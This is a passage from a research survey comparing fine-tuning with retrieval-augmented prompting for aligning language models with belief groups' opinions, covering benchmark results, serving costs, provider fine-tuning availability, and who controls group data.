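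## Comparisons with fine-tuning on fidelity to groups

A developer can fine-tune a model once on a group's texts or ratings instead of searching them for every question. The evaluations of SPICA and ValuesRAG used only other ways of prompting as baselines, not a model fine-tuned on the same group data, so they provide no evidence on which approach works better.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for survey answers in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. In one condition they put five of a group's earlier survey results in the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the model on the whole collection. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the groups' real answers, but the retrieval condition also had disadvantages unrelated to retrieval.

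### Five retrieved results against training on all of them

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from American opinion polls. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 22 groups such as Protestants, atheists, Republicans and people in the South. Each item records the share of a group that chose each option. About 500 of the test questions come from OpinionQA, which uses other Pew polls, and 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

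The simplest prompt contained the group's name and the question. The retrieval prompt also included how the group had answered the five training questions most similar to the test question, as measured by an embedding model. For a question about school prayer, the retrieved questions might be about religious symbols in public buildings or trust in teachers. The fine-tuned models received only the group's name and the question.

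The table gives the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers on OpinionQA, so lower is better. Assigning every option the same probability gives a distance of 0.178. Resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, which is about the best any method could do.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group label | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
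| Group label and five retrieved results | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

With Llama 3 70B, prompting with the label alone closed 27% of the gap between the uniform guess and the resampled respondents. Adding retrieved results to the prompt reduced this to 8%, while fine-tuning closed 57%. All four models were less accurate with retrieved results than with the label alone. On the General Social Survey, adding retrieved results helped two models and hurt the other two. Fine-tuning again did best with every model, so its advantage wasn't limited to Pew's style of question.

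Compared with the best prompt for each model, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't follow from these averages.)

The researchers collected predictions differently for the two prompts, so the poor performance with retrieved results does not show that a group's past answers mislead a model. With the label alone, they read the prediction from the probabilities that the model assigned to the option letters. With retrieved results, the model had to write its predicted percentages in JSON, a structured data format. Suh and colleagues suspect that this format explains part of the poor performance. The models were base models, which continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions, so a strict output format was probably hard for them. Wu and Bodhwani warn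 against treating option probabilities and self-reported percentages as interchangeable.

The comparison may also have excluded the questions that are easiest for retrieval. The researchers looked for nearly identical questions in the training set and OpinionQA, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.87. They probably removed these pairs, which would have prevented the fine-tuned models from memorising answers, but also prevented the search from finding a past poll on the same question, which a designer would want to use if one were available.

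A fairer test would add the retrieved results in plain text and still measure the option probabilities. It would also use newer models, since these four date from 2023 and 2024. The gap is large enough that fine-tuning might well still do better, but we can learn little from its size about retrieval with a well-designed prompt.

### Training on the whole distribution of answers

To fine-tune the models, Suh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices that are added to some of them. The training minimises

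$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{q,g}\left[\sum_a p_H(a\mid q,g)\log\frac{p_H(a\mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a\mid q,g)}\right],$$

where $p_H$ is the share of group $g$ that gave answer $a$ to question $q$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it puts a heavy penalty on leaving out an answer that people give.

Suppose 80% of evangelical parents favour prayer time. One model predicts 60% and another predicts 99%. Both are wrong by about 20 percentage points, but the loss is 0.09 for the first and 0.43 for the second, because the second predicts that almost no parents object.

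How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on the training target. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 it reached with the label alone. Training on the full distribution of answers gave 0.106. Fine-tuning therefore need not cause the loss of variety that Zhang and colleagues found, provided the training target includes the disagreement within each group.

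A model could also come closer to every group just by getting better at predicting Americans in general. To check this, Suh and colleagues compared the real answers of people at one level of education with the model's answers for people at another. Real respondents' answers differ more as their education levels get further apart. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern, although its training had included only two of the six levels, so the label did affect its answers. The base model with a label in the prompt did not reproduce the pattern.

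### New groups, new questions and new topics

A belief group may have no polls to train on, so it matters whether the gains carry over to groups outside the training set. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the label prompt and the resampled respondents for the 22 training groups, and 43.1% for other groups. Among people aged 18 to 29, for example, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.185 to 0.096. The distance for resampled respondents was 0.023, so fine-tuning closed $(0.185-0.096)/(0.185-0.023)\approx55\%$ of the gap. The smallest gains were for people who chose "other" as their race (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

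These groups were not entirely new. The training set had no age groups, but it included young people's answers within those of women, Democrats, Southerners and other groups. "Very conservative" was a new label, but "conservative" was already in the training set. The lower figure for Orthodox Christians may be more typical for small religious communities, although small samples also make their real answers harder to estimate.

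The amount of training data is another limit. With a random quarter of the training set, the models reached 72% to 78% of their full improvement, but that quarter still contained about 800 questions, each with answers from 22 groups. The experiment doesn't show how well fine-tuning works with a few dozen letters from one association of parents, a kind of collection that retrieval can use immediately.

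Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, to match the combined answers of all respondents. Training used 70% of 1,506 OpinionQA questions, and the rest were reserved for validation and testing. The study had no group labels, so it shows how well the training carries over to new questions, but not how well it carries over to new groups.

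The baselines in this study adjusted the model's *temperature*, a number that makes its probabilities more or less even without changing their order. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 98% and the public is split 60–40 in favour, a higher temperature can correct the prediction. Adjusting the temperature cannot correct a model that gives the less popular answer the higher probability.

The untrained model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the fine-tuned model on questions it had not seen. Just making the model less confident therefore achieved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced the distance to 0.11, but this requires the real answers, so it couldn't be used for prediction.

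The same problem could affect other comparisons, because a model trained as a chatbot often puts nearly all its probability on one option. In the SubPOP experiments, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 with a label alone, far worse than the uniform guess, and 0.109 after fine-tuning. Much of that improvement may come from better-calibrated confidence rather than from what the model learned about groups. A prompting baseline should get the same temperature adjustment before anyone compares it with a fine-tuned model.

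Using additional Pew data, Jo also trained models on one topic at a time and tested them on seven others. Results improved for almost every combination. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology companies and testing on online culture. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. This explains which gains were largest, but lower confidence would help on any topic and could account for much of the general improvement.

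Fine-tuning also had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most topics in a general knowledge test, though its free-form answers looked unchanged. A second model, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on the knowledge test but cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A model with one billion parameters may be easier to damage than a large one. Still, a developer who fine-tunes on option letters or very short answers should check whether the model can still write a full account of a group's view.

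### Training a model to use a group's examples

Some methods combine examples in the prompt with training. In *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), a separate small network learns to predict a group's preferences from a few of its earlier ones. The language model's parameters don't change.

During training, the network receives the data of one group at a time, such as the shares of Republicans who chose each option in a set of survey questions. Each pair of a question and a possible answer becomes an embedding $x_i$, and the group's preference for that answer is $y_i$. The network sees the first $m$ preferences and has to predict the rest. Training aims to raise

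$$\mathbb E_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g\mid x_{1:n}^g,\,y_{1:m}^g\big)\right].$$

The network does this for many groups and learns to infer one preference from others, so it can then predict a new group's preferences from a handful of examples. The design also makes the order of the examples irrelevant, whereas order is one source of error in ordinary prompts.

Researchers tested Group Preference Optimization on 22 American groups from OpinionQA and on 14 countries, using two models from 2023. The baselines included a prompt with the group's label, a prompt with examples of its answers, and a separate fine-tuned model for each group. Group Preference Optimization did 7.1% better than the best baseline for the American groups and 8.4% better for the countries. These results suggest that combining prompting with fine-tuning works better than either method alone, but they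 don't show whether prompting or per-group fine-tuning works better.

The network scores answers but doesn't write them. On a question about school prayer, a language model could draft five replies, and the network could predict which one evangelical parents would prefer. If no draft mentions the father's objection to teacher-led prayer, the chosen reply won't either.

*Spectrum Tuning* fine-tunes the language model to make better use of examples in its prompt. Sorensen developed it after finding that ordinary instruction training makes models worse at following subjective judgments and at matching varied answers. The training data comes from more than 40 datasets that involve differences between people, randomness or uncertainty. Each prompt describes a task and lists inputs with their outputs in random order, and the model learns only from its predictions of the outputs. For example, a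 prompt might list ten jokes with one person's ratings, which the model has to predict one after another. The aim is for the model to learn to work out patterns from examples in general, including for people and tasks outside the training data.

Research on individuals, rather than groups, most clearly separates the effects of training from those of examples. Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with parameter-efficient fine-tuning for personalisation. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) removed one component at a time from a system that predicts how a particular person will label a text. The system used Gemma 3 12B with an early version of Spectrum Tuning, further fine-tuning on each dataset, and an average of 16 to 35 of the person's earlier ratings in the prompt.

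The next table gives the prediction error for four tasks. The first and last columns are error rates, and the middle two are average distances on a rating scale.

| Version | Irony (506 raters) | Sarcasm (872 raters) | Paraphrases (4 raters) | Logical inference (4 raters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and many examples | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Training and one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
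| Many examples, no training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

The trained model with one example did better than the untrained model with many on the two tasks with tens of thousands of training ratings, but worse on the two tasks with about 1,500 each. The same pattern held when Sorensen and Choi combined the individual predictions into a distribution for all raters. This suggests that fine-tuning helps when there is a lot of data and that examples in the prompt matter more when there is little. However, the two smaller tasks had only 50 test items each and differed from the larger ones in other ways.

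Training can be a poor way to store what is particular to one person, as the paraphrase task shows. The model had trained on 400 ratings from each of four people, and the prompt identified the person. Even so, the error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when only one of that person's ratings remained in the prompt. But every training sequence contained many ratings by the same person, so the model had learned to rely on them. Training without examples in the prompt might have made it store more about each rater.

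Spectrum Tuning significantly reduced the error on the irony task, from 0.303 to 0.289, and had no significant effect on the other three tasks. These results come from an early version and don't establish how useful the method is in general.

Sorensen and Choi picked the examples at random and left the effect of example selection to later work. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in the same competition, focused on how to choose a person's past ratings for the prompt. Its system came second, with an error of 0.300 on irony and 0.172 on sarcasm. The two systems differed in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to be a test of retrieval against training.

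Examples might also help less with belief groups than with individuals. One person's ratings tend to be consistent, but the ratings of 50 evangelical parents will contradict each other, so the model can infer less from a few of them.

### Community models and steered activations

The methods described so far predict survey answers or ratings. *Modular Pluralism*, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also produces written answers that cover several views. For each of several communities, it fine-tunes a separate language model on that community's texts. Each community model writes a comment on the question. A main model then summarises the comments for Overton pluralism, selects one for steerable pluralism, or combines the predicted answers for distributional pluralism.

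The design resembles retrieval-augmented prompting with one call per group, except that the group's material comes from a trained model rather than a store of texts. It therefore has the same weakness when a group is missing. Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting the comments can't restore a community for which nobody built a model. The comments also have no text numbers, so a reader can't check whether any member of the community wrote something similar.

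In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared Modular Pluralism with two other methods. Ethos, a persona-prompting method, has one model answer in several roles. Their own method changes a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

For each of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness and honour, VISPA uses contrasting texts to find a direction $v$ in the activations that is associated with the value. It then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations $h$ at a given layer,

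$$\hat h=h+\lambda v,$$

which makes the model's text express the value more strongly. VISPA picks the six values most relevant to a question, writes a separate comment for each, and gives the comments to a main model. It doesn't fine-tune a language model, though it does train small components that set the strength $\lambda$.

In the next table, coverage is the share of listed values that the answer contains, and accuracy measures whether an answer reflects a requested value. The distributional measure is Jensen–Shannon distance, where lower is better. The health figures are averages over seven main models, and the general figures are for Llama 2 13B.

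| Test | Default answer | Modular Pluralism | Persona prompting | VISPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health, coverage | 26.9% | 20.3% | 29.9% | 36.4% |
| General, coverage | not listed | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| General, accuracy | not listed | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| General, distance | not listed | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The fine-tuned community models did worse than persona prompting in all four rows. On health questions, they also covered fewer values than the default answer with six of the seven main models. This is the reverse of the SubPOP result, where fine-tuning did better than prompting.

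The difference in training data is a plausible explanation. SubPOP trains on a group's answers to survey questions and is tested on more survey questions. A community model trains on whatever its community has written, and the main model must then keep the useful part of its comment when summarizing. Suh and colleagues found something similar when they tested Modular Pluralism. The method chose the most common answer more often than a prompted model did, with an error rate of 55.6% compared with 72.7%, but its predicted distributions had a distance of 0.285, worse than the uniform guess.

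All these figures for Modular Pluralism come from researchers presenting a competing method, who may not have achieved Modular Pluralism's best performance. The coverage scores also depend on an automatic judge, and the table includes no measure of validity.

VISPA's results are encouraging for a method that needs no group data when it answers, but people in different belief groups can share a value. Strengthening "tradition" might produce an argument for prayer at school. The father in text 2 also values tradition, but it leads him to keep prayer at home. A system would need his letter, or other evidence from parents like him, to identify this view. Zheng and colleagues' baselines don't include retrieval, so it is unknown whether retrieving texts like his would have raised coverage further.

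### Which method has the better evidence for each kind of answer

Fine-tuning has better evidence than retrieval-augmented prompting for matching the frequencies of opinions in a population. In SubPOP, its advantage appeared with four models and on two families of surveys, but the retrieval prompt was weak, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A designer who already has a recent poll on the exact question needs neither method.

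When a model follows one group and only has to choose among survey options, fine-tuning again has the advantage, and the results on individual raters suggest adding examples to the prompt as well. For written answers, no study was found that compares fine-tuning with retrieval from the same group's data by asking members of the group which answer they prefer. SPICA's scenario bank would suit such a study. A researcher could fine-tune one model on the ratings, use the same ratings as examples for another, and have new raters from each group compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

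We found no comparison of retrieval and fine-tuning for answers that cover several views. The nearest evidence is that persona prompting outperformed community models, but persona prompting uses no texts from the groups. The SubPOP result shouldn't be applied here, because a model that correctly predicts that 20% of evangelical parents oppose prayer time still can't report that one of them doesn't want whoever teaches his son on Tuesday to pray for him.

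A system could combine the two methods, using a fine-tuned model to estimate how many people in each group support prayer time and retrieved letters to give their reasons. The answer would have to keep the estimates separate from the letters, since a reader can check a quoted letter but not a percentage that a model predicted.

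## What each method costs and who controls it

Without a direct test of which method produces more faithful answers, people may have to choose based on cost and control. For both methods, the largest expense is often having people write or rate the texts beforehand.

Chen and colleagues paid 12 dollars an hour to the 544 people who rated responses for SPICA's scenarios. The median session took 30 minutes, so the ratings cost about $544\times0.5\times12=3{,}264$ dollars, excluding any platform fees and the researchers' own time. Each person judged 15 scenarios, so one person's ratings of one scenario cost about 40 cents.

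Two raters per group for each scenario was very few. Having ten raters from each of four groups judge one model's responses to 360 scenarios would cost $360\times4\times10\times0.4=5{,}760$ dollars. Testing the finished answers costs extra with either method. SPICA's two tests used another 360 people, which would cost about 2,160 dollars if their sessions were as long.

Chen and colleagues consider their way of collecting ratings inefficient. They drew questions from existing conversations, many of which involved no disagreement or repeated the same one. They suggest having a model interview group members to find the questions that divide them.

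Preparing the data for search costs very little. OpenAI's *Pricing*, a list from September 2026, gives 13 cents per million tokens for its larger embedding model. Ten thousand letters of 300 tokens each contain 3 million tokens, so indexing them would cost 39 cents. Opinion tags like those in O-RAG cost more because a language model has to read every letter. With 500 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of tags per letter, tagging would cost about 26 dollars at 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens.

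### When training pays for itself

Retrieval adds a cost to every answer. For example, retrieving five 300-token letters from each of four groups would add 6,000 tokens to the prompt. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at 2 dollars per million input tokens, so the letters would add 1.2 cents per answer. With the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra, at 8 dollars, they would add 4.8 cents. At Sol's price, what Chen and colleagues paid their 544 raters would cover the retrieved letters for 272,000 answers.

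A designer who uses OpenAI's hosted search instead of running their own pays an extra $2.50 per thousand searches. Searching four groups separately then adds one cent per question, nearly as much as the letters cost.

Fine-tuning has a cost at the start and can then work with a short prompt. It becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{extra}}}$$

answers, where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training and $c_{\text{extra}}$ is the extra cost of an answer with retrieval. OpenAI charges 25 dollars per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Three passes over the ten thousand letters use 9 million tokens and cost 225 dollars. With an extra cost of 1.2 cents, the break-even point is $225/0.012=18{,}750$ answers.

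This is slightly too favourable to fine-tuning, because OpenAI charges more for running a tuned model. The ordinary version of GPT-4.1 costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 8 dollars per million output tokens, and a tuned version costs 3 and 12 dollars. If the question and instructions take 200 tokens and the answer takes 400, an answer costs 1.56 cents with retrieval and 0.54 cents from the tuned model. The difference of 1.02 cents moves the break-even point to about 22,000 answers.

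The comparison changes substantially if the designer can use a newer model for retrieval. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. For its Work and Codex products, OpenAI lists Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. The next table uses those rates and includes training costs, but not data collection or search costs.

| Number of answers | GPT-4.1 with retrieved letters | Tuned GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Luna with retrieved letters |
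| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16 dollars | 230 dollars | 1 dollar |
| 22,000 | 343 dollars | 344 dollars | 18 dollars |
| 100,000 | 1,560 dollars | 765 dollars | 82 dollars |

Luna with 6,000 tokens of letters in the prompt costs less per answer than the tuned GPT-4.1 with no letters, so fine-tuning GPT-4.1 never saves money compared with using Luna. Nobody seems to have tested whether Luna would report the letters as faithfully.

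Prices also change too fast for a break-even figure to last. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by roughly 80% in July 2026. A cut of that size reduces the cost of including the retrieved letters to about a fifth, so a training run that costs the same as before needs about five times as many answers to break even.

A developer who tunes an open model and runs it on a rented machine pays for the machine even when nobody is using it. At a hypothetical 2 dollars an hour, it costs 1,440 dollars a month. Saving 1.2 cents per answer would cover that only if the model gave at least 120,000 answers a month. Low-rank adaptation lowers the cost of serving many groups, because several sets of added matrices can share one copy of the original model.

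### Separate calls, waiting time and caching

Calling the model once per group costs more than putting all the letters in one prompt. Suppose each group's call has 200 tokens of instructions and produces a 150-token position, and the merging call reads the four positions plus another 200 tokens of instructions. At Sol's prices, producing a final answer of 400 tokens this way costs about 2.5 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for a single call. Two-thirds of the difference comes from generating the intermediate positions, since output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The difference would be larger with a reasoning model, which generates additional tokens in every call. Training a separate community model for each group doesn't avoid this expense, because it still requires generating one comment per group and a summary.

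Waiting time grows less than cost because the group calls can run at the same time. A user waits for the search, the slowest group call and the merging call. Methods that search in several rounds, such as *DIVERGE*, must finish one round before starting the next. A tuned model that answers directly from the question needs only one call with a short prompt, so it should usually be the fastest.

With *prompt caching*, a provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one. For Sol, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million cached tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, but it also charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes.

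Ordinary retrieval gains little from this because each question brings different letters into the prompt. The templates given earlier would gain nothing because they start with the question. To benefit, the designer would have to put the fixed text first and the question last.

Caching works well for a small store that fits entirely in the prompt. Suppose four groups have contributed 40 letters each, or 48,000 tokens. Caching them with the first question costs 12 cents, and each later question within the half hour costs 0.48 cents. Retrieving 20 letters costs 1.2 cents every time. Both methods have cost 19.2 cents after 16 questions, and including every letter is cheaper from then on. It also removes the risk that the search leaves out the father who opposes teacher-led prayer, though the model could still overlook his letter among the 159 others.

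Systems that retrieve the same material for every question can benefit too. In ValuesRAG, for example, a person's three profiles could go at the start of every prompt.

### Changing, deleting and tracing texts

With retrieval, the designer can read and edit the group's material at any time, whereas fine-tuning does not store any letter in a separate part of the model.

| Task | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
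| --- | --- | --- |
| Add or remove a group | Add or remove its texts and adjust the prompt | Retrain the model, or train a separate one for the group |
| Correct a text | Replace it and compute a new embedding | Retrain |
| Delete a contributor's data | Delete the text, its embedding and anything made from it | Delete the training copy and retrain without it |
| Trace a sentence to its source | Follow the text number and check the text | No direct link to a text |
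| Keep behaviour stable | Fix the store, the embedding model and the language model | Keep the same tuned model running |
| Work with a closed model | Use any model that accepts enough text | Depend on the provider to offer training |

Suppose the father who wrote text 2 changes his mind and now accepts a silent minute that nobody leads. With retrieval, the designer replaces his letter, and the next answer can include his new view. With fine-tuning, the old view stays in the model until the next training run. Monthly retraining at 225 dollars would cost 2,700 dollars a year, and the designer would also need to test each new version. Chen and colleagues prefer examples in the prompt partly because keeping a trained model up to date with people's values often requires complete retraining.

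Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the father's letter. Jo's small model, for example, lost general knowledge after training on opinion polls. Replacing a letter in a store does not change the model's parameters, so it affects only answers whose prompts include the new letter or would have included the old one.

Deletion takes more care than the table suggests. If the father withdraws his letter, his words may remain in a summary, a cached prompt or a saved answer. A designer can find these copies only if the system has recorded what it made from each text. With fine-tuning, deleting the training file doesn't remove the letter's influence on the model. The clearest remedy is to retrain from the original model without the letter. If each group has its own model, only the evangelical parents' model needs retraining.

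Neither method can completely remove a group. The language model learned about evangelical Christians in training, before anyone collected these letters, and can still describe the group without them. A designer who removes a group's texts because they are unreliable should therefore also instruct the model not to state that group's position.

Numbered citations make an answer easier to check, but the model can attach the wrong number to a sentence or cite a letter that only partly supports it, so a reader still has to open the letter. With a tuned model, a reader can only search the training texts for something similar, and a match wouldn't prove that the sentence came from there.

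Fine-tuning is more stable than retrieval. Wu and Bodhwani describe training as the more durable choice when information about preferences must persist across prompts. With retrieval, if two parents ask about school prayer in different words, the system may retrieve different letters and give them different accounts of the same group. A new embedding model can also change which letters are retrieved for every question. A designer who wants to reproduce an old answer therefore has to save the retrieved letters with it.

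Retrieval works with closed models, but Chen and colleagues warn that the built-in safeguards of models such as GPT-4o may limit steering in ways that no prompt can overcome. A model asked to give a group's firm recommendation might refuse or add qualifications that the group never made. Chen and colleagues also note that responses may not always follow the class the prompt asks for, either because of safeguards or because the class doesn't suit the question.

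### Which developers still offer fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. In July it also excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with their smaller versions, on 14 January 2027, and tuned models follow the same schedule as their base models. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on 6 January can use the result for eight days. OpenAI announced these shutdowns on 14 October, three months in advance, although its policy is normally to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. In an earlier notice in *Deprecations*, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

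In February, Microsoft announced that current users of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on its Foundry platform could continue to fine-tune them (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Both models date from 2024, so these customers get a tuned model but give up two years of progress.

Google still offers fine-tuning for a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and explains the process in the tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. But in an earlier forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer describes running a service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. Google didn't offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model at the time, so the developer had nothing to move to.

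Google also tunes open models such as Llama 3.1 for its customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes low-rank adaptation as cheaper than full fine-tuning and able to work with less data, but gives full fine-tuning the higher potential quality. The developer can also keep a copy of an open model and run it for as long as the hardware lasts. For a group that wants stable behaviour over several years, fine-tuning an open model is therefore much safer than fine-tuning a hosted closed one.

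The closing of OpenAI's platform affects retrieval less, because a store of letters isn't tied to one model. When GPT-4.1 shuts down, the designer can send the same letters to another model. But the new model may read or balance them differently, so the designer has to repeat the tests with reversed group order, swapped labels and missing texts.

### Who decides which groups exist

Anyone who can edit the retrieval collection can tilt the answers towards one side. Whoever chooses the groups also affects how much space each view gets.

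Chen and colleagues say their choice of groups for SPICA is not an endorsement of dividing people by party and religion. They think culture, community or identity might separate groups better, with less risk of adding to social divisions. Their raters also had no mandate to speak for anyone else. A religious Republican in the study, for example, gave her own opinion of a chatbot's replies, and the system treated her ratings as evidence about religious Republicans.

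A group can instead agree on a statement together. For example, the association of evangelical parents could discuss school prayer, vote and submit one text. That text would have more authority than two letters that happened to arrive, but it might leave out the father's objection if he were outvoted. Chen and colleagues add that this deliberation is expensive if each group has to meet again for every set of guidelines. A store could hold group statements and individual letters under different labels. An answer could then include both the association's support for prayer time and some members' objection to teachers leading it.

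The people who supply the possible views have as much influence as those who judge them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that raters can't choose a view that nobody offered them. They recommend asking who proposed the views, who judged them relevant or defensible, and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges. If the designer offers evangelical parents only "prayer time" and "no prayer time", recruiting ten times as many raters won't reveal the father's position. Fine-tuning a model on their choices would leave the same gap.

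People may also object to being placed in a group. O-RAG infers facts about authors from their posts, such as how long they have been selling. Agrawal and colleagues used these categories only in aggregate, and they advise anyone who deploys such a system to get consent and avoid drawing conclusions about individuals. The issue is more serious for belief groups. A mother who mentions church in a letter about school lunches hasn't agreed to be listed in a database as an evangelical. Letting contributors choose and change their own labels would avoid this and probably make the labels more accurate.

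Agrawal and colleagues also warn against hidden filtering. If an operator removes letters that seem extreme, the bias remains, but readers can't tell what is missing. Some letters have to be removed, such as threats or letters that name a child. The operator could publish the rules and the number of letters removed from each group, so that members of each group could see whether they were losing more than others.

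An organisation that fine-tunes a model could also publish its training texts, let groups review them and retrain after complaints. But a complaint about one letter is far easier to act on when the letter is in a retrieval store, and the person who complained can check the result the same day.

### Echo chambers and groups that default answers fit badly

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two risks in their own project. If every group builds AI tools around its own values, the tools may reinforce what each group already thinks. Serving each group separately could also deepen political and religious divisions. They conclude that developers should balance such tools against efforts to find common ground.

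SPICA argues for serving groups separately because a default answer also favours somebody's values. It cites research in which models reflected the norms of their designers and of majority populations. SPICA's gains were small and uncertain, so the argument rests more on fairness than on a proven benefit. It is still reasonable, because without adapted answers people would get whatever leaning the default already has.

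The risk of an echo chamber depends on what the adaptation changes. SPICA's ratings concern how a chatbot should reply. If one group prefers a polite refusal and another prefers a list of arguments, following those preferences seems unlikely to isolate the groups from each other. An answer on school prayer written only from evangelical parents' letters is riskier. It would leave out the child who stays seated, and it would drop the default answer's point that public schools may not legally organise prayer. A parent preparing for a school board meeting would be worse off without either.

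This suggests using group ratings more freely to choose how an answer is written than to choose what it says. Chen and colleagues say that SPICA can't handle factual accuracy, so legal and other facts need a separate source that is the same for every group. On public disputes, a system could show several groups' views by default and give a single group's view, labeled with that group's name, when the user asks for it.

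Adding five letters from one more group takes 1,500 tokens, which costs only 0.3 cents at Sol's price, so cost is a poor reason to leave the other groups out. The greater obstacle is that some users may like the broader answer less, as critics of coverage scores argue.

SPICA's experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it measured ratings of single answers, not what people knew or believed after using the system. A longer study could give some parents answers adapted to their own group and others answers that cover several groups. After a few months, the researchers could ask each parent to explain why the other side disagrees, and have members of that side judge the explanation.
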